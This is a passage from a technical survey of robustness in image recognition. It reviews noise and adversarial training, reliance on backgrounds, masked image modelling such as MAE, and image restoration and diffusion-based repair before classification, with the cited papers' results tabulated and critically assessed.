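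Leaving half of each batch clean mostly solves the problem. With each scheme at its best noise level, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% when every image had noise to 85.0% when half did, and accuracy in fog rose from 71.5% to 78.7%. The difference was larger on the ImageNet subset, where adding noise to every image gave 46.7%, worse than standard training, and adding it to half gave 55.2%. Some specialisation remained, since the loss at a noise level of 0.2 was about 1.6 times the loss at 0.45.

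This also helps explain the earlier disagreements about noise training. Rusak and colleagues found that a single noise level of 0.5 worked better than a mixture of levels, but they always left half of each batch clean. Yin and colleagues drew a random noise level for every image, and their ResNet-50 lost ten points in fog, whereas Rusak and colleagues saw a loss of two.

The linear model partly explains why training against changes of length 0.1 helps with corruptions whose average length on CIFAR-10-C ranges from 0.4 to 13. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically changes a linear score by $0.05\,\|w\|_2$, because most of its length points in directions that don't affect the score. A worst-case change of length 0.1 alters the score by $0.1\,\|w\|_2$, twice as much, although it is 28 times shorter than the noise. This reasoning doesn't apply to fog, whose effects on the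 score do not cancel out as those of random noise do.

### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training also fails to improve accuracy under some natural shifts. On the ImageNet subset, the networks that Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained at the best Euclidean radius had the same accuracy on renditions as networks given standard training (33.2%), and slightly lower accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A (5.5% against 5.9%). Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training does harm under some shifts because it makes networks rely more on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but do not define the class, such as the water behind a sea turtle. Core features are those that define the class, such as the turtle's shell and feet.

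Their argument starts from a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from inputs $X$ with weights $\theta$. With an attacker, the squared loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\|\theta\|_q$ is the Euclidean norm of the weights for a Euclidean attack and the sum of their absolute values for a max-norm attack. Only the core features determine $Y$, so standard training with enough data puts no weight on the others. The added term changes that.

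When a spurious feature almost duplicates a core one in the training data, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or 0.5 on each, and make nearly the same predictions. A Euclidean attacker can shift the output by $\epsilon$ in the one-feature model but only by $0.71\epsilon$ in the two-feature model, because it must divide the perturbation between two inputs. Adversarial training against this attacker therefore favours using both features. A max-norm attacker can change both inputs by the full $\epsilon$, so splitting the weight doesn't help.

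The max-norm result changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, weights of 0.25 on each feature give nearly the same predictions as before ($0.25 + 3\times0.25 = 1$), but the max-norm attacker can shift the output by only $0.5\epsilon$. An image's background can be a large-scale cue, since turning sea into land takes far more than a faint change to each pixel. In simulations, models that used all the features were more vulnerable than models restricted to the core ones once the researchers broke the correlation between the core and spurious features.

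Moayeri and colleagues then compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks with standard ones in several ways. The twenty were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 for each of five perturbation radii under the Euclidean norm and five under the max norm.

- On ObjectNet, which contains household objects photographed in people's homes against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. On ImageNet-C, where the original background stays in the picture, they did not.
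- On ImageNet-9, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class or from random classes. The random backgrounds did more harm to nine of the ten Euclidean networks than to the standard ones, and to five of the ten max-norm networks. For the ResNet-50 with a Euclidean radius of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its value, compared with 9.7% for standard training.
- On Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water. The drop in accuracy on mismatched birds was larger than for standard training in all ten Euclidean networks and six of the ten max-norm ones.
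- When they added noise to different parts of a picture, Euclidean networks trained at larger radii became less sensitive to noise on the object, relative to noise elsewhere. Max-norm networks showed this on a ten-class dataset but not on a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes.

The evidence for Euclidean training is consistent across these tests and matches the theory. The evidence for max-norm training, which accounts for most of RobustBench, is weak, at five or six networks out of ten. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so its results can't show that backgrounds alone are responsible. The theory treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but they can overlap in a photograph.

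The findings seem to conflict with the common view that networks are vulnerable to attacks because they rely on spurious features, but both can be true if some spurious features are easier to attack than others. Adversarial training discourages the use of a faint texture that happens to predict the label, because an attacker can easily change it. It can encourage reliance on the background, which is no more relevant to the class but is hard to change within the perturbation radius.

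An experiment by Moayeri and colleagues directly supports this. They gave most CIFAR-10 images from five of the classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a slight green tint, then trained ordinary networks on the images. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

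## Does masked image modelling produce robust models?

Augmentation and adversarial training change the labelled images a network trains on. Masked image modelling adds an earlier stage, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of images without using labels. The best-known version is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. It uses a vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into square patches and, at every layer, uses a mechanism called attention to update its representation of each patch with information from all the others.

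1. Cut a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Remove 147 of them at random, which leaves 49.
3. Pass the 49 visible patches, each tagged with its position, through the encoder, which is the network that developers will later use.
4. Put a placeholder at each of the 147 empty positions and pass all 196 items through a small decoder, which predicts the pixel values of every patch.
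5. Compute the error on the hidden patches and update the encoder and decoder to lower it.
6. After many passes through the training set, discard the decoder, add a classifier to the encoder, and train both on whole images with labels. This last stage is fine-tuning.

With three colour channels, a patch holds 768 values. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true values of patch $i$ and $\hat x_i$ the prediction, the pre-training loss is

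$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}=\frac{1}{147}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{1}{768}\,\|\hat x_i-x_i\|_2^2 .$$

The version with the best results first subtracts each patch's mean from its values and divides by their standard deviation. A patch with values 90, 100, 100, 110 then has the target −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41, and so does one with 50, 100, 100, 150. The target keeps the pattern inside the patch and drops its brightness and contrast.

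Hiding three quarters of the image makes the task hard enough to be useful, since a network can often fill a single gap by extending the lines and textures around it. It also saves time because the encoder processes only the visible patches. Pre-training a large ViT for 800 epochs took 15.4 hours on 128 specialised processors, compared with 42.4 hours when the encoder also processed placeholders for the hidden patches.

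### What hiding patches can teach

Each time an image comes up in pre-training, the encoder receives a different random quarter of its patches, and the decoder must predict the rest from the encoder's output. This favours features that stay much the same whichever patches are visible, which should help when something covers part of an object. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) masked the same image in 100 random ways and found that the feature vectors pointed in nearly the same direction and had similar lengths (92.4 to 95.4 in one example).

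A real occluder, such as a lamp post, covers one connected region and adds content of its own, whereas MAE removes scattered patches and leaves nothing in their place. When He and colleagues masked large blocks instead, at the same 75% ratio, a large ViT's accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 84.9% to 82.8%.

The masked image modelling loss does not directly train the encoder to tolerate a new style. The target for a hidden patch of fur is the original fur, so the encoder has to represent texture, and it is never trained to predict the same target from a sketch or painting of the same animal. Fine detail also seems to matter, since accuracy fell slightly when He and colleagues replaced the pixel targets with a compressed version that kept only the main components of each patch.

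### Blur and occlusion after fine-tuning

Shrivastava and colleagues tested a fine-tuned ViT-B MAE on 50 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% under the mildest Gaussian blur to 80.8% under the strongest. Accuracy depended mainly on the width of the blur's averaging window, ranging from 87.4% to 89.8% with a 5-pixel window and from 81.2% to 82.6% with a 7-pixel window. Even the widest window, 11 pixels, is narrower than a patch, so these blurs left the coarse layout of the image intact.

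To test occlusion, the researchers hid the most attended patches first, estimating each patch's contribution to the prediction by multiplying the attention weights through all the layers. Accuracy remained high with half the patches hidden and fell sharply once more than 60% were hidden, but it was still 60.8% with 90% hidden. The network therefore doesn't depend on a few key patches.

It is less clear that masked pre-training produced this robustness, because Shrivastava and colleagues give no results for a ViT-B with purely supervised training on the same images. The standard fine-tuning recipe for MAE includes CutMix, which splices images together and so teaches some tolerance of occlusion by itself. The ten classes also seem easier than average, since accuracy on them under mild blur is higher than the 83.6% that He and colleagues report for clean images across all 1,000 classes.

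Shrivastava and colleagues report accuracy above 75% on many ImageNet-C corruptions, including all the weather types, defocus and motion blur, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, but a steeper decline under noise. They also say the model performs poorly on the renditions in ImageNet-R and the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, but they give no figures for either.

### MAE against supervised training

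He and colleagues provide a supervised baseline with the same architecture as the MAE networks. The supervised networks trained on the same images with much the same augmentation, but for fewer epochs in total. The table covers base (86 million parameters), large (304 million) and huge (632 million) networks.

| | Base, supervised | Base, MAE | Large, supervised | Large, MAE | Huge, supervised | Huge, MAE |
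|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 82.3 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| ImageNet-C mCE (%) | 45.8 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | 27.2 | 35.9 | 29.6 | 57.1 | 33.1 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | 49.4 | 48.3 | 50.9 | 59.9 | 50.3 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) | 35.6 | 34.5 | 37.5 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 49.6 |

Supervised training performs much worse than MAE only at the two larger model sizes, although He and colleagues state this conclusion without that limit. At the base size, MAE has better clean accuracy but does worse on corruptions, renditions and sketches. ImageNet-A is the only robustness test where it does better. The low ImageNet-A score that Shrivastava and colleagues noticed is not a sign that masking does harm there, because supervised training scores even lower.

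The benefit of MAE grows with model size because supervised training improves little with size. From the base model to the huge one, accuracy on renditions rises by one point with supervised training and by 16 points with MAE. Overfitting is a likely reason, since a very large network can memorise a million labels. In MAE pre-training, however, each image supplies more than 110,000 target values, and the hidden patches change each time. If so, MAE models are robust on renditions because MAE trains large networks well, not because they learn anything specific about style.

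### Hiding frequencies instead of patches

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, hide part of an image's Fourier spectrum. Unlike the frequency-domain augmentation described earlier, their method uses no labels during pre-training and trains the network to restore the missing frequencies.

For each image, the method draws a circle of radius 16 around the lowest frequencies. Half the time it keeps only the waves inside the circle, which leaves a blurry picture, and half the time only those outside, which leaves mostly outlines. The circle contains about 800 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel, or 1.6%, but these carry most of an ordinary photograph's energy. The method turns the remaining waves back into an image, and the encoder and a one-layer decoder produce a full picture from it. If $\Omega$ is the set of hidden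 frequencies, $\mathcal{F}_o$ the original spectrum and $\mathcal{F}_r$ the spectrum of the output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MFM}}=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega}\big|\mathcal{F}_r(u,v)-\mathcal{F}_o(u,v)\big| .$$

The loss penalises errors in both amplitude and phase. Hiding only high or only low frequencies gave a ViT-B about 82.4% clean accuracy after fine-tuning, and alternating between the two gave 83.1%.

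The researchers compared this with three other pretext tasks, which are used only to pre-train a network: sharpening a blurred image, removing Gaussian noise, and restoring an image after a large reduction in resolution. All the ViT-Bs below had 300 epochs of pre-training on ImageNet, except the supervised one, and then ordinary fine-tuning. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack.

| Pre-training of ViT-B | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C mCE (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | PGD attack (%) |
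|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 81.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 32.0 | 21.2 |
| Hidden patches (MAE) | 82.9 | 52.3 | 31.5 | 48.3 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| Low resolution | 82.4 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| Blur | 81.7 | 49.2 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Noise | 82.7 | 47.8 | 30.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 | 24.3 |
| Hidden frequencies | 83.1 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 48.6 | 34.8 | 24.4 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that these tasks are generally more robust than patch masking. The table supports this for corruptions and attacks, where all four tasks beat MAE. The support is weaker for the other shifts, since MAE beats three of the four on ImageNet-A and deblurring is worse than MAE on all three natural test sets.

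The gains over supervised training are also modest. Pre-training on noise removal lowered the mCE by only 0.7 points, although ImageNet-C includes noise, perhaps because fine-tuning uses images without noise and the network may lose some of what it learned. The results also depend on the architecture. For a ResNet-50, hiding frequencies improved the mCE from 77.0% to 74.2%, but every pretext task in the comparison lowered accuracy under the PGD attack, from 3.4% to between 1.8% and 2.3%.

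### Adding adversarial examples to pre-training

MAE's poor accuracy under attack suggests combining it with adversarial training. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *AEMIM*, without labels. The attacker looks for an altered image $x_a$ whose features differ as much as possible from those of the original:

$$\max_{\|x_a-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|E(x_a^m)-E(x^m)\big\|_2 ,$$

where $E$ is the encoder, the superscript $m$ stands for masking, and $\epsilon$ is 2/255. The search takes two PGD steps from a random start. The network then reconstructs the original image twice, once from the visible patches of $x$ and once from those of $x_a$, and training minimises the average of the two losses. As in AdvProp, the altered images have their own normalisation layers, which developers discard afterwards.

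An attacker designed to raise the reconstruction loss itself worked less well. The loss fell far lower on altered images than on clean ones, so the network seemed to be learning the extra task at the expense of the main one.

A ViT-B pre-trained for 800 epochs with AEMIM did better on all four test sets than one pre-trained for 1,600 epochs with MAE. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 38.0% on ImageNet-A, from 48.3% to 50.6% on ImageNet-R and from 34.5% to 36.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, and the mCE fell from 51.7% to 49.3%. The supervised ViT-Bs tested by He and colleagues (45.8%) and Xie and colleagues (48.5%) still had lower mCEs. With the smaller ViT-S, the average improvement across the four test sets was only 0.4 points.

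AEMIM was only slightly more robust to attacks than MAE. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a max-norm radius of 0.002, about half of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, its accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 11.9% for MAE. Under a single-step attack, AEMIM scored 44.3% against MAE's 42.8% at a radius of 1/255, but 32.1% against 33.0% at 8/255. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less robust than adversarially trained networks, which is unsurprising because its fine-tuning includes no attacks.

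Each epoch takes about 2.3 times as long as with MAE. A faster version, which alters a quarter of the images with one attack step each, takes 1.3 times as long and keeps most of the gains on shifted images.

### Objective, recipe, architecture and data

The two supervised ViT-Bs show how much the training recipe matters. They have the same architecture and learned from the same images, yet their accuracy on ImageNet-R is 44.7% in one paper and 49.4% in the other. MAE's 48.3% is better than the first and worse than the second. The better supervised recipe also has a lower mCE than every pretext task that Xie and colleagues tried. Against either baseline, MAE improves a ViT-B's results on ImageNet-A and worsens them on ImageNet-C.

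Some later papers combine the four test sets into one score by averaging the three accuracies with 100 minus the mCE. MAE scores 41.8 on this measure, and the better supervised baseline scores 41.6. *Wavelet-Driven Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports 43.9 for a variant that needs 13% of MAE's computation, and AEMIM scores 44.0. Both methods lead MAE and the supervised baseline by about two points.

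Robustness can differ much more between networks than between pretext tasks. Without pre-training, the ViT-B in the tests by Xie and colleagues has an mCE of 48.5% and the ResNet-50 has one of 77.0%, whereas the choice of pretext task changes the ViT-B's mCE by at most six points. Size and training recipe may explain most of the gap between the two networks. Attention probably isn't the main reason, because the convolutional ConvNeXt-base had an mCE of 53.6% in the filter-selection experiments.

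It is less clear how other kinds of pre-training affect robustness. Contrastive methods such as MoCo v3 teach a network to give two altered copies of one image similar features, and self-distilled methods such as DINO teach it to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, ViT-Bs reach 82.8% clean accuracy with DINO, 83.2% with MoCo v3 and 83.6% with MAE. He, Xie, Xiang and their colleagues compare these methods with MAE only on clean accuracy, so their results don't show how robustness compares at equal data and size. It may differ, because contrastive methods rely on strong augmentation such as colour changes, which rewards features that ignore colour, whereas adding colour changes to MAE's pre-training lowered its accuracy.

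Models can tolerate missing patches without pre-training on label-free reconstruction. *SupMAE* (2022) adds labels to MAE's pre-training, so that the network also classifies each image from its visible patches, and reports better robustness than either MAE or standard supervised pre-training. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), a supervised baseline reached 82.9% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet with 75% of each image hidden. Robustness to masking is evidently separate from robustness to noise. Of the three methods in that paper, the one that did best on masked images, with 86.3%, did worst on noisy ones, with 83.0% against 87.5% for the supervised baseline.

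Robustness gains from extra data can be mistaken for gains from a better pre-training objective. *From Semantics to Pixels* (2026) reports an average robustness score 1.8 points above MAE for its method, which also learns from other kinds of data about each scene. The method scores only 0.9 points above MultiMAE, an earlier method that also uses such data.

Li, Savarese and Hoi (2022), in *Masked Unsupervised Self-Training for Label-Free Image Classification*, come closest to separating the effect of the objective from that of the data. They tuned CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, on ImageNet photographs without labels. Self-training on these photographs, where the model learns from its own confident predictions, lowered the ImageNet-C mCE from 70.7% to 55.2%. Adding masked modelling, with a term that ties the features of hidden patches to those of the whole image,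 lowered it to 53.4%, so most of the gain came from self-training.

The same tuning reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.7% to 68.7% and on ImageNet-A from 49.9% to 41.6%. Masked modelling did not prevent the model from specialising in the style of its new training images. When Li and colleagues instead applied the same method to each set's unlabelled test images, accuracy rose to 87.3% on ImageNet-R and 56.9% on ImageNet-A.

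## Does repairing an image before classifying it help?

Restoration can protect a network that cannot be retrained. If $y$ is the degraded image, $R$ the restorer and $f$ the classifier, the prediction becomes $f(R(y))$. The restorer's only information about the particular scene comes from $y$, so it can help only by putting that information into a form that $f$ handles better.

### Image quality and recognition

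Most restorers learn to reproduce clean images. Training minimises a pixel distance such as $\|R(y)-x\|$, where $x$ is the clean original, and developers often score the result by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{(\text{brightness range})^2}{\text{mean squared error}} .$$

A PSNR of 32 dB means a typical pixel error of about 2.5% of the brightness range, or six levels in an 8-bit image. A restorer trained for recognition minimises the recognition loss, $\ell(f(R(y)),\text{label})$, rather than pixel error, so a change to the image matters only if it affects the classifier's output.

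Improving an image's quality can conflict with making it easier to classify. PSNR weights every pixel equally, so an error in the few pixels that distinguish two faces barely changes the score. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Restore What Matters* that strong denoising can erase the fine textures that identify a person. A restoration model also fills in lost detail with what was typical of its training images, such as a symmetrical face, so the result can be sharper but less like the person in the picture. Restoration also leaves faint traces that people may not notice but that could affect a classifier, since adversarial examples show that unnoticeable changes can alter a network's output.

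### Haze and darkness before object detection

An object detector finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and rises when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) generally counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

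They made their training images hazy with a standard physical model. If an object has brightness $J$ and lies at distance $d$, the camera records

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the haze and $\beta$ its density. Suppose a car of brightness 40 stands in front of a wall of brightness 120, with $A = 220$ and $\beta d = 1$. The camera records about 154 and 183, so a contrast of 80 levels shrinks to 29.

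The researchers trained the restorers to remove this haze using 8,111 images with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The synthetic test used another 2,734 images from the same source, with haze added by the same model. The real test used RTTS, a set of 4,322 photographs taken in actual haze, none of which were used in training. In a parallel experiment on darkness, the researchers artificially darkened the training images and tested on both darkened images and real low-light photographs. All scores below are mAP with the YOLOv10 detector.

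| | Synthetic haze | Real haze | Synthetic darkness | Real darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 50.5 | 42.6 | 62.1 | 49.2 |
| SFNet (haze) or LLFormer (darkness) | 77.9 | 45.5 | 65.6 | 46.3 |
| ConvIR (haze) or Retinexformer (darkness) | 79.9 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 47.6 |
| The same pair, trained in alternation with the detector | 80.5 | 46.5 | 66.9 | 47.5 |
| LR-YOLO | 82.5 | 49.2 | 70.6 | 53.8 |

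SFNet gained 27.4 points on synthetic haze but only 2.9 on real haze. With RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, ConvIR raised the score on synthetic haze from 51.5 to 76.0 but left the score on real haze unchanged at 43.7.

Part of the difference comes from what the pictures contain, so even a perfect dehazer would leave the detector with unfamiliar, crowded scenes. RTTS pictures have almost seven labelled objects each, compared with 2.4 in the synthetic test set, and cars make up 62% of the objects, compared with 18%.

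The small gain on real haze may also be an artefact of the comparison. In another of the paper's tables, YOLOv10 without restoration scores 46.0 on real haze, above SFNet's 45.5. This detector was probably trained on synthetic haze, while the one that scored 42.6 was trained on clear images. If so, restoration added almost nothing beyond what the detector could learn by training on hazy images.

Both restorers lowered the score on real low-light photographs. The artificial darkening raises each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power between 1.5 and 5, which turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into a value between 0.03 and 0.35. It adds no noise, whereas real low-light photographs are noisy. A restorer that brightens the picture also brightens the noise.

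Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to sensitivity. A function's Lipschitz constant $C$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, so that $\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le C\,\|x_1-x_2\|$. They estimated this factor image by image and found values between 1 and 3.5 for the restorer and nearly ten times as large for the detector. If a restorer can double a small change and a detector can multiply it by 20, the two in sequence can multiply it by up to 40. When the researchers slightly altered the haze density, nearly half of the detector's features shifted despite the restoration, and in one pair of images the detector missed a car in one of the two. This test is better evidence than the constants, which are hard to compare because a restorer outputs a picture and a detector outputs boxes and scores.

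Their own method, LR-YOLO, uses restoration as a training exercise. The detector reads the hazy image directly, but its first three stages also feed a small branch that reconstructs the clean picture. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}} + 0.01\,\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\| ,$$

where the first term is the detection loss, the second is the reconstruction error, and the third penalises sensitivity to small changes in the parameters. Adding only the reconstruction task raised YOLOv10 from 46.0 to 48.1 on real haze, and adding both terms raised it to 49.2. PGD adversarial training, by contrast, cut the score of the related detector YOLOv8 from 49.3 to 40.8, which fits the losses in fog that Rusak, Kireev and their colleagues measured.

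The same experiments show that image quality can matter little for detection. ConvIR raised the PSNR of the synthetic hazy images from 13.5 to 25.4, while IA, which trains adjustable image filters together with the detector, lowered it slightly to 13.1. YOLOv8 still scored about the same with both, 80.5 with ConvIR and 80.6 with IA. But IA did worse on real haze (47.7 against 49.3), so training for recognition did not make the repair more general.

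### Smoke, motion blur and turbulent air

Restorers can do more damage in conditions they were not trained for. Yoon, Han and colleagues (2026), in *EgoXtreme*, recorded 775 minutes of video with smart glasses while 15 people handled tools, swung sports equipment or searched for emergency supplies, often in poor light or smoke. The task was to estimate an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation in three dimensions. The researchers gave the pose estimator PicoPose the correct box around each object, so its errors did not come from failing to find the object.

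They then repaired the images with existing networks for deblurring, dehazing and brightening. The figures are the percentage of poses in which the average distance between the predicted and true object surfaces was at most 30% of the object's diameter.

| Repair | Sports | Maintenance | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 63.3 | 51.7 |
| Deblurring | 22.2 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| Dehazing | – | 57.7 | 37.7 |
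| Brightening | 22.1 | 58.1 | 46.8 |
| Deblurring and brightening | 21.0 | 53.3 | 43.7 |

Every repair lowered this score. At a stricter limit of 10% of the diameter, dehazing cut success in the emergency scenes from 15.1% to 4.7%, although brightening raised it slightly in sports, from 2.8% to 2.9%. Yoon and colleagues explain that the emergency scenes contain patchy smoke, where the dehazing network produced strong artefacts, and that brightening added noise to very dark or high-contrast pictures. Some repaired images looked better to people even though the pose estimates were worse.

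These averages cover all the lighting conditions, including well-lit scenes without smoke, so some of the loss may come from repairing images that needed no repair. Guo and colleagues tackled this problem in face recognition.

One study used videos of people filmed from far away, sometimes from kilometres away. Air of uneven temperature bends the light, so each part of a face shifts and blurs differently from moment to moment. A restoration network trained on simulated turbulence repaired the videos before a standard face recogniser processed them. Plain restoration raised the share of genuine matches that the system accepted, but it also made the right person slightly less likely to appear among the top 20 candidates.

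To train the restorer for recognition, the researchers passed each restored video through a step that aligns the face, then through the recogniser, and used the recognition loss to update the restorer. Real long-distance footage has no clean counterpart to serve as a target for image quality. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original restorer, $R_0$, and penalised the new one for departing from it:

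$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recognition}} + \lambda\,\|R_0(y)-R(y)\|_1 .$$

They also trained a gate, a small classifier that skips restoration when a video is already good enough or restoring it would probably make the match worse. In one test set of 1,689 videos, the right person ranked first both before and after restoration in 63.5% of cases.

| | No repair | Plain restoration | Plain restoration with gate | Recognition loss only | Joint training |
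|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine matches accepted, at 0.1% false matches (%) | 62.6 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Right person in top 20 (%) | 87.2 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Known people missed in an open search (%) | 51.2 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 49.9 |
| PSNR on simulated turbulence | – | 31.9 | – | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Training with only the recognition loss destroyed the restorer's ability to restore images and led to more missed people in the open search than plain restoration did. Guo and colleagues suggest that the restorer overfitted limited real footage. Keeping the second loss term avoided this and gave the best result on all three recognition measures, but the improvement over no repair was at most 1.5 points and the test covers only 424 people. One of the paper's tables lists the last column's figures under joint training and the gate together, while another lists them under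 joint training alone, so how much joint training contributed is uncertain.

Plain restoration did better on a subset chosen for long-range turbulence, where it raised the top-20 rate from 45.3% to 46.7%. Adding real low-quality footage to the recogniser's training data had a larger effect. In a separate test, it raised the top-20 rate from 65.1% to 73.9% without any repair, and repairing the test videos as well added only 0.6 points.

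### How a diffusion model repairs an image

The restorers above learned to undo particular kinds of damage. A diffusion model learns only from ordinary images to which its developers add random noise, so in principle it can repair damage that was absent from its training. The forward process adds a little noise at each of many steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t ,$$

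where $\epsilon_t$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta_t$ is a small number fixed in advance. (Here $\epsilon$ is noise, not a perturbation radius.) Because a sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, one formula jumps straight to step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the retained signal fraction. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0, where only noise remains.

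With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$ and pixel values between −1 and 1, the formula multiplies the image by $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ and adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.447$. If the original image had fine grain, with a random error of standard deviation 0.1 at each pixel, scaling reduces that to 0.089. The grain and the new noise together have a standard deviation of 0.456 instead of 0.447, so the grainy image now looks like a clean image with 2% more noise than usual.

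If haze had brightened a whole region by 0.4, scaling would reduce that to 0.36. Over a block of 16 by 16 pixels, the added noise mostly cancels and shifts the average by only about $0.447/16 = 0.028$, so the haze remains some 13 times as strong as the noise. Noising therefore hides fine grain but not broad haze, for the same reason that averaging neighbouring pixels removes noise but not fog.

The reverse process removes the noise again. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the noise in an image by minimising $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2$ on clean images with known noise. Rearranging the forward formula turns each prediction into an estimate of the clean image:

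$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

In the example above, a pixel of brightness 0.5 with a noise draw of 1 becomes 0.894. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the estimate is $1 - 0.5\times 0.9 = 0.55$, close to the true value. A single estimate from heavy noise tends to be blurry, so the model takes many small steps and predicts the noise afresh at each one:

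$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon' ,$$

where $\epsilon'$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength.

To repair an image with a diffusion model, developers add noise up to some step $N$ and then run the reverse steps. The corruption survives if $N$ is too small, but if $N$ is too large, the noise also hides the object, and the diffusion model may replace it with a different one.

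### Diffusion-Driven Adaptation

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffusion-Driven Adaptation (DDA), which eases this choice by using the original image to steer the reverse steps. Both the diffusion model and the classifier train on ordinary ImageNet images and stay fixed afterwards. For each test image $x_0$, the method works as follows.

1. Noise the image to step $N$ with the forward formula.
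2. Take one reverse step, which proposes a slightly cleaner image.
3. Estimate the final clean image $\hat x_0$ from the current noise prediction.
4. Shrink both $x_0$ and $\hat x_0$ by a factor of 4 and enlarge them again, which leaves only their coarse structure. Call this operation $\phi$.
5. Adjust the proposal to make the two coarse versions more alike, by subtracting $w\,\nabla\|\phi(x_0)-\phi(\hat x_0)\|_2$ with $w = 6$.
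6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.
7. Classify the original and the repaired image, and average the two sets of class probabilities.

The last step guards against bad repairs by averaging the classifier's predictions for the original and repaired images. The more confident prediction usually decides the outcome. If the classifier gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1 on the original, and "dog" 0.3 and "cat" 0.7 on a badly repaired copy, the average still favours "dog" by 0.6 to 0.4.

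Steps 4 and 5 matter a great deal for noise. On shot noise at the highest severity, a ResNet-50 reached 19.5% accuracy on images repaired without guidance, 20.7% on images generated from pure noise with guidance, and 48.7% with both noising and guidance. For glass blur, guidance slightly lowered accuracy, from 13.9% to 12.0%, because it also ties the result to the blurred original. The standard setting of $w$ is not the best for every corruption. Halving it raised accuracy to 17.9% on glass blur and from 32.3% to 38.0% on elastic distortion, and lowered it by only half a point on shot noise.

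The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C, again at the highest severity. Swin is a vision transformer, and T and B stand for the tiny and base sizes.

| | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image only (%) | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| Repaired image only (%) | 28.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.8 |
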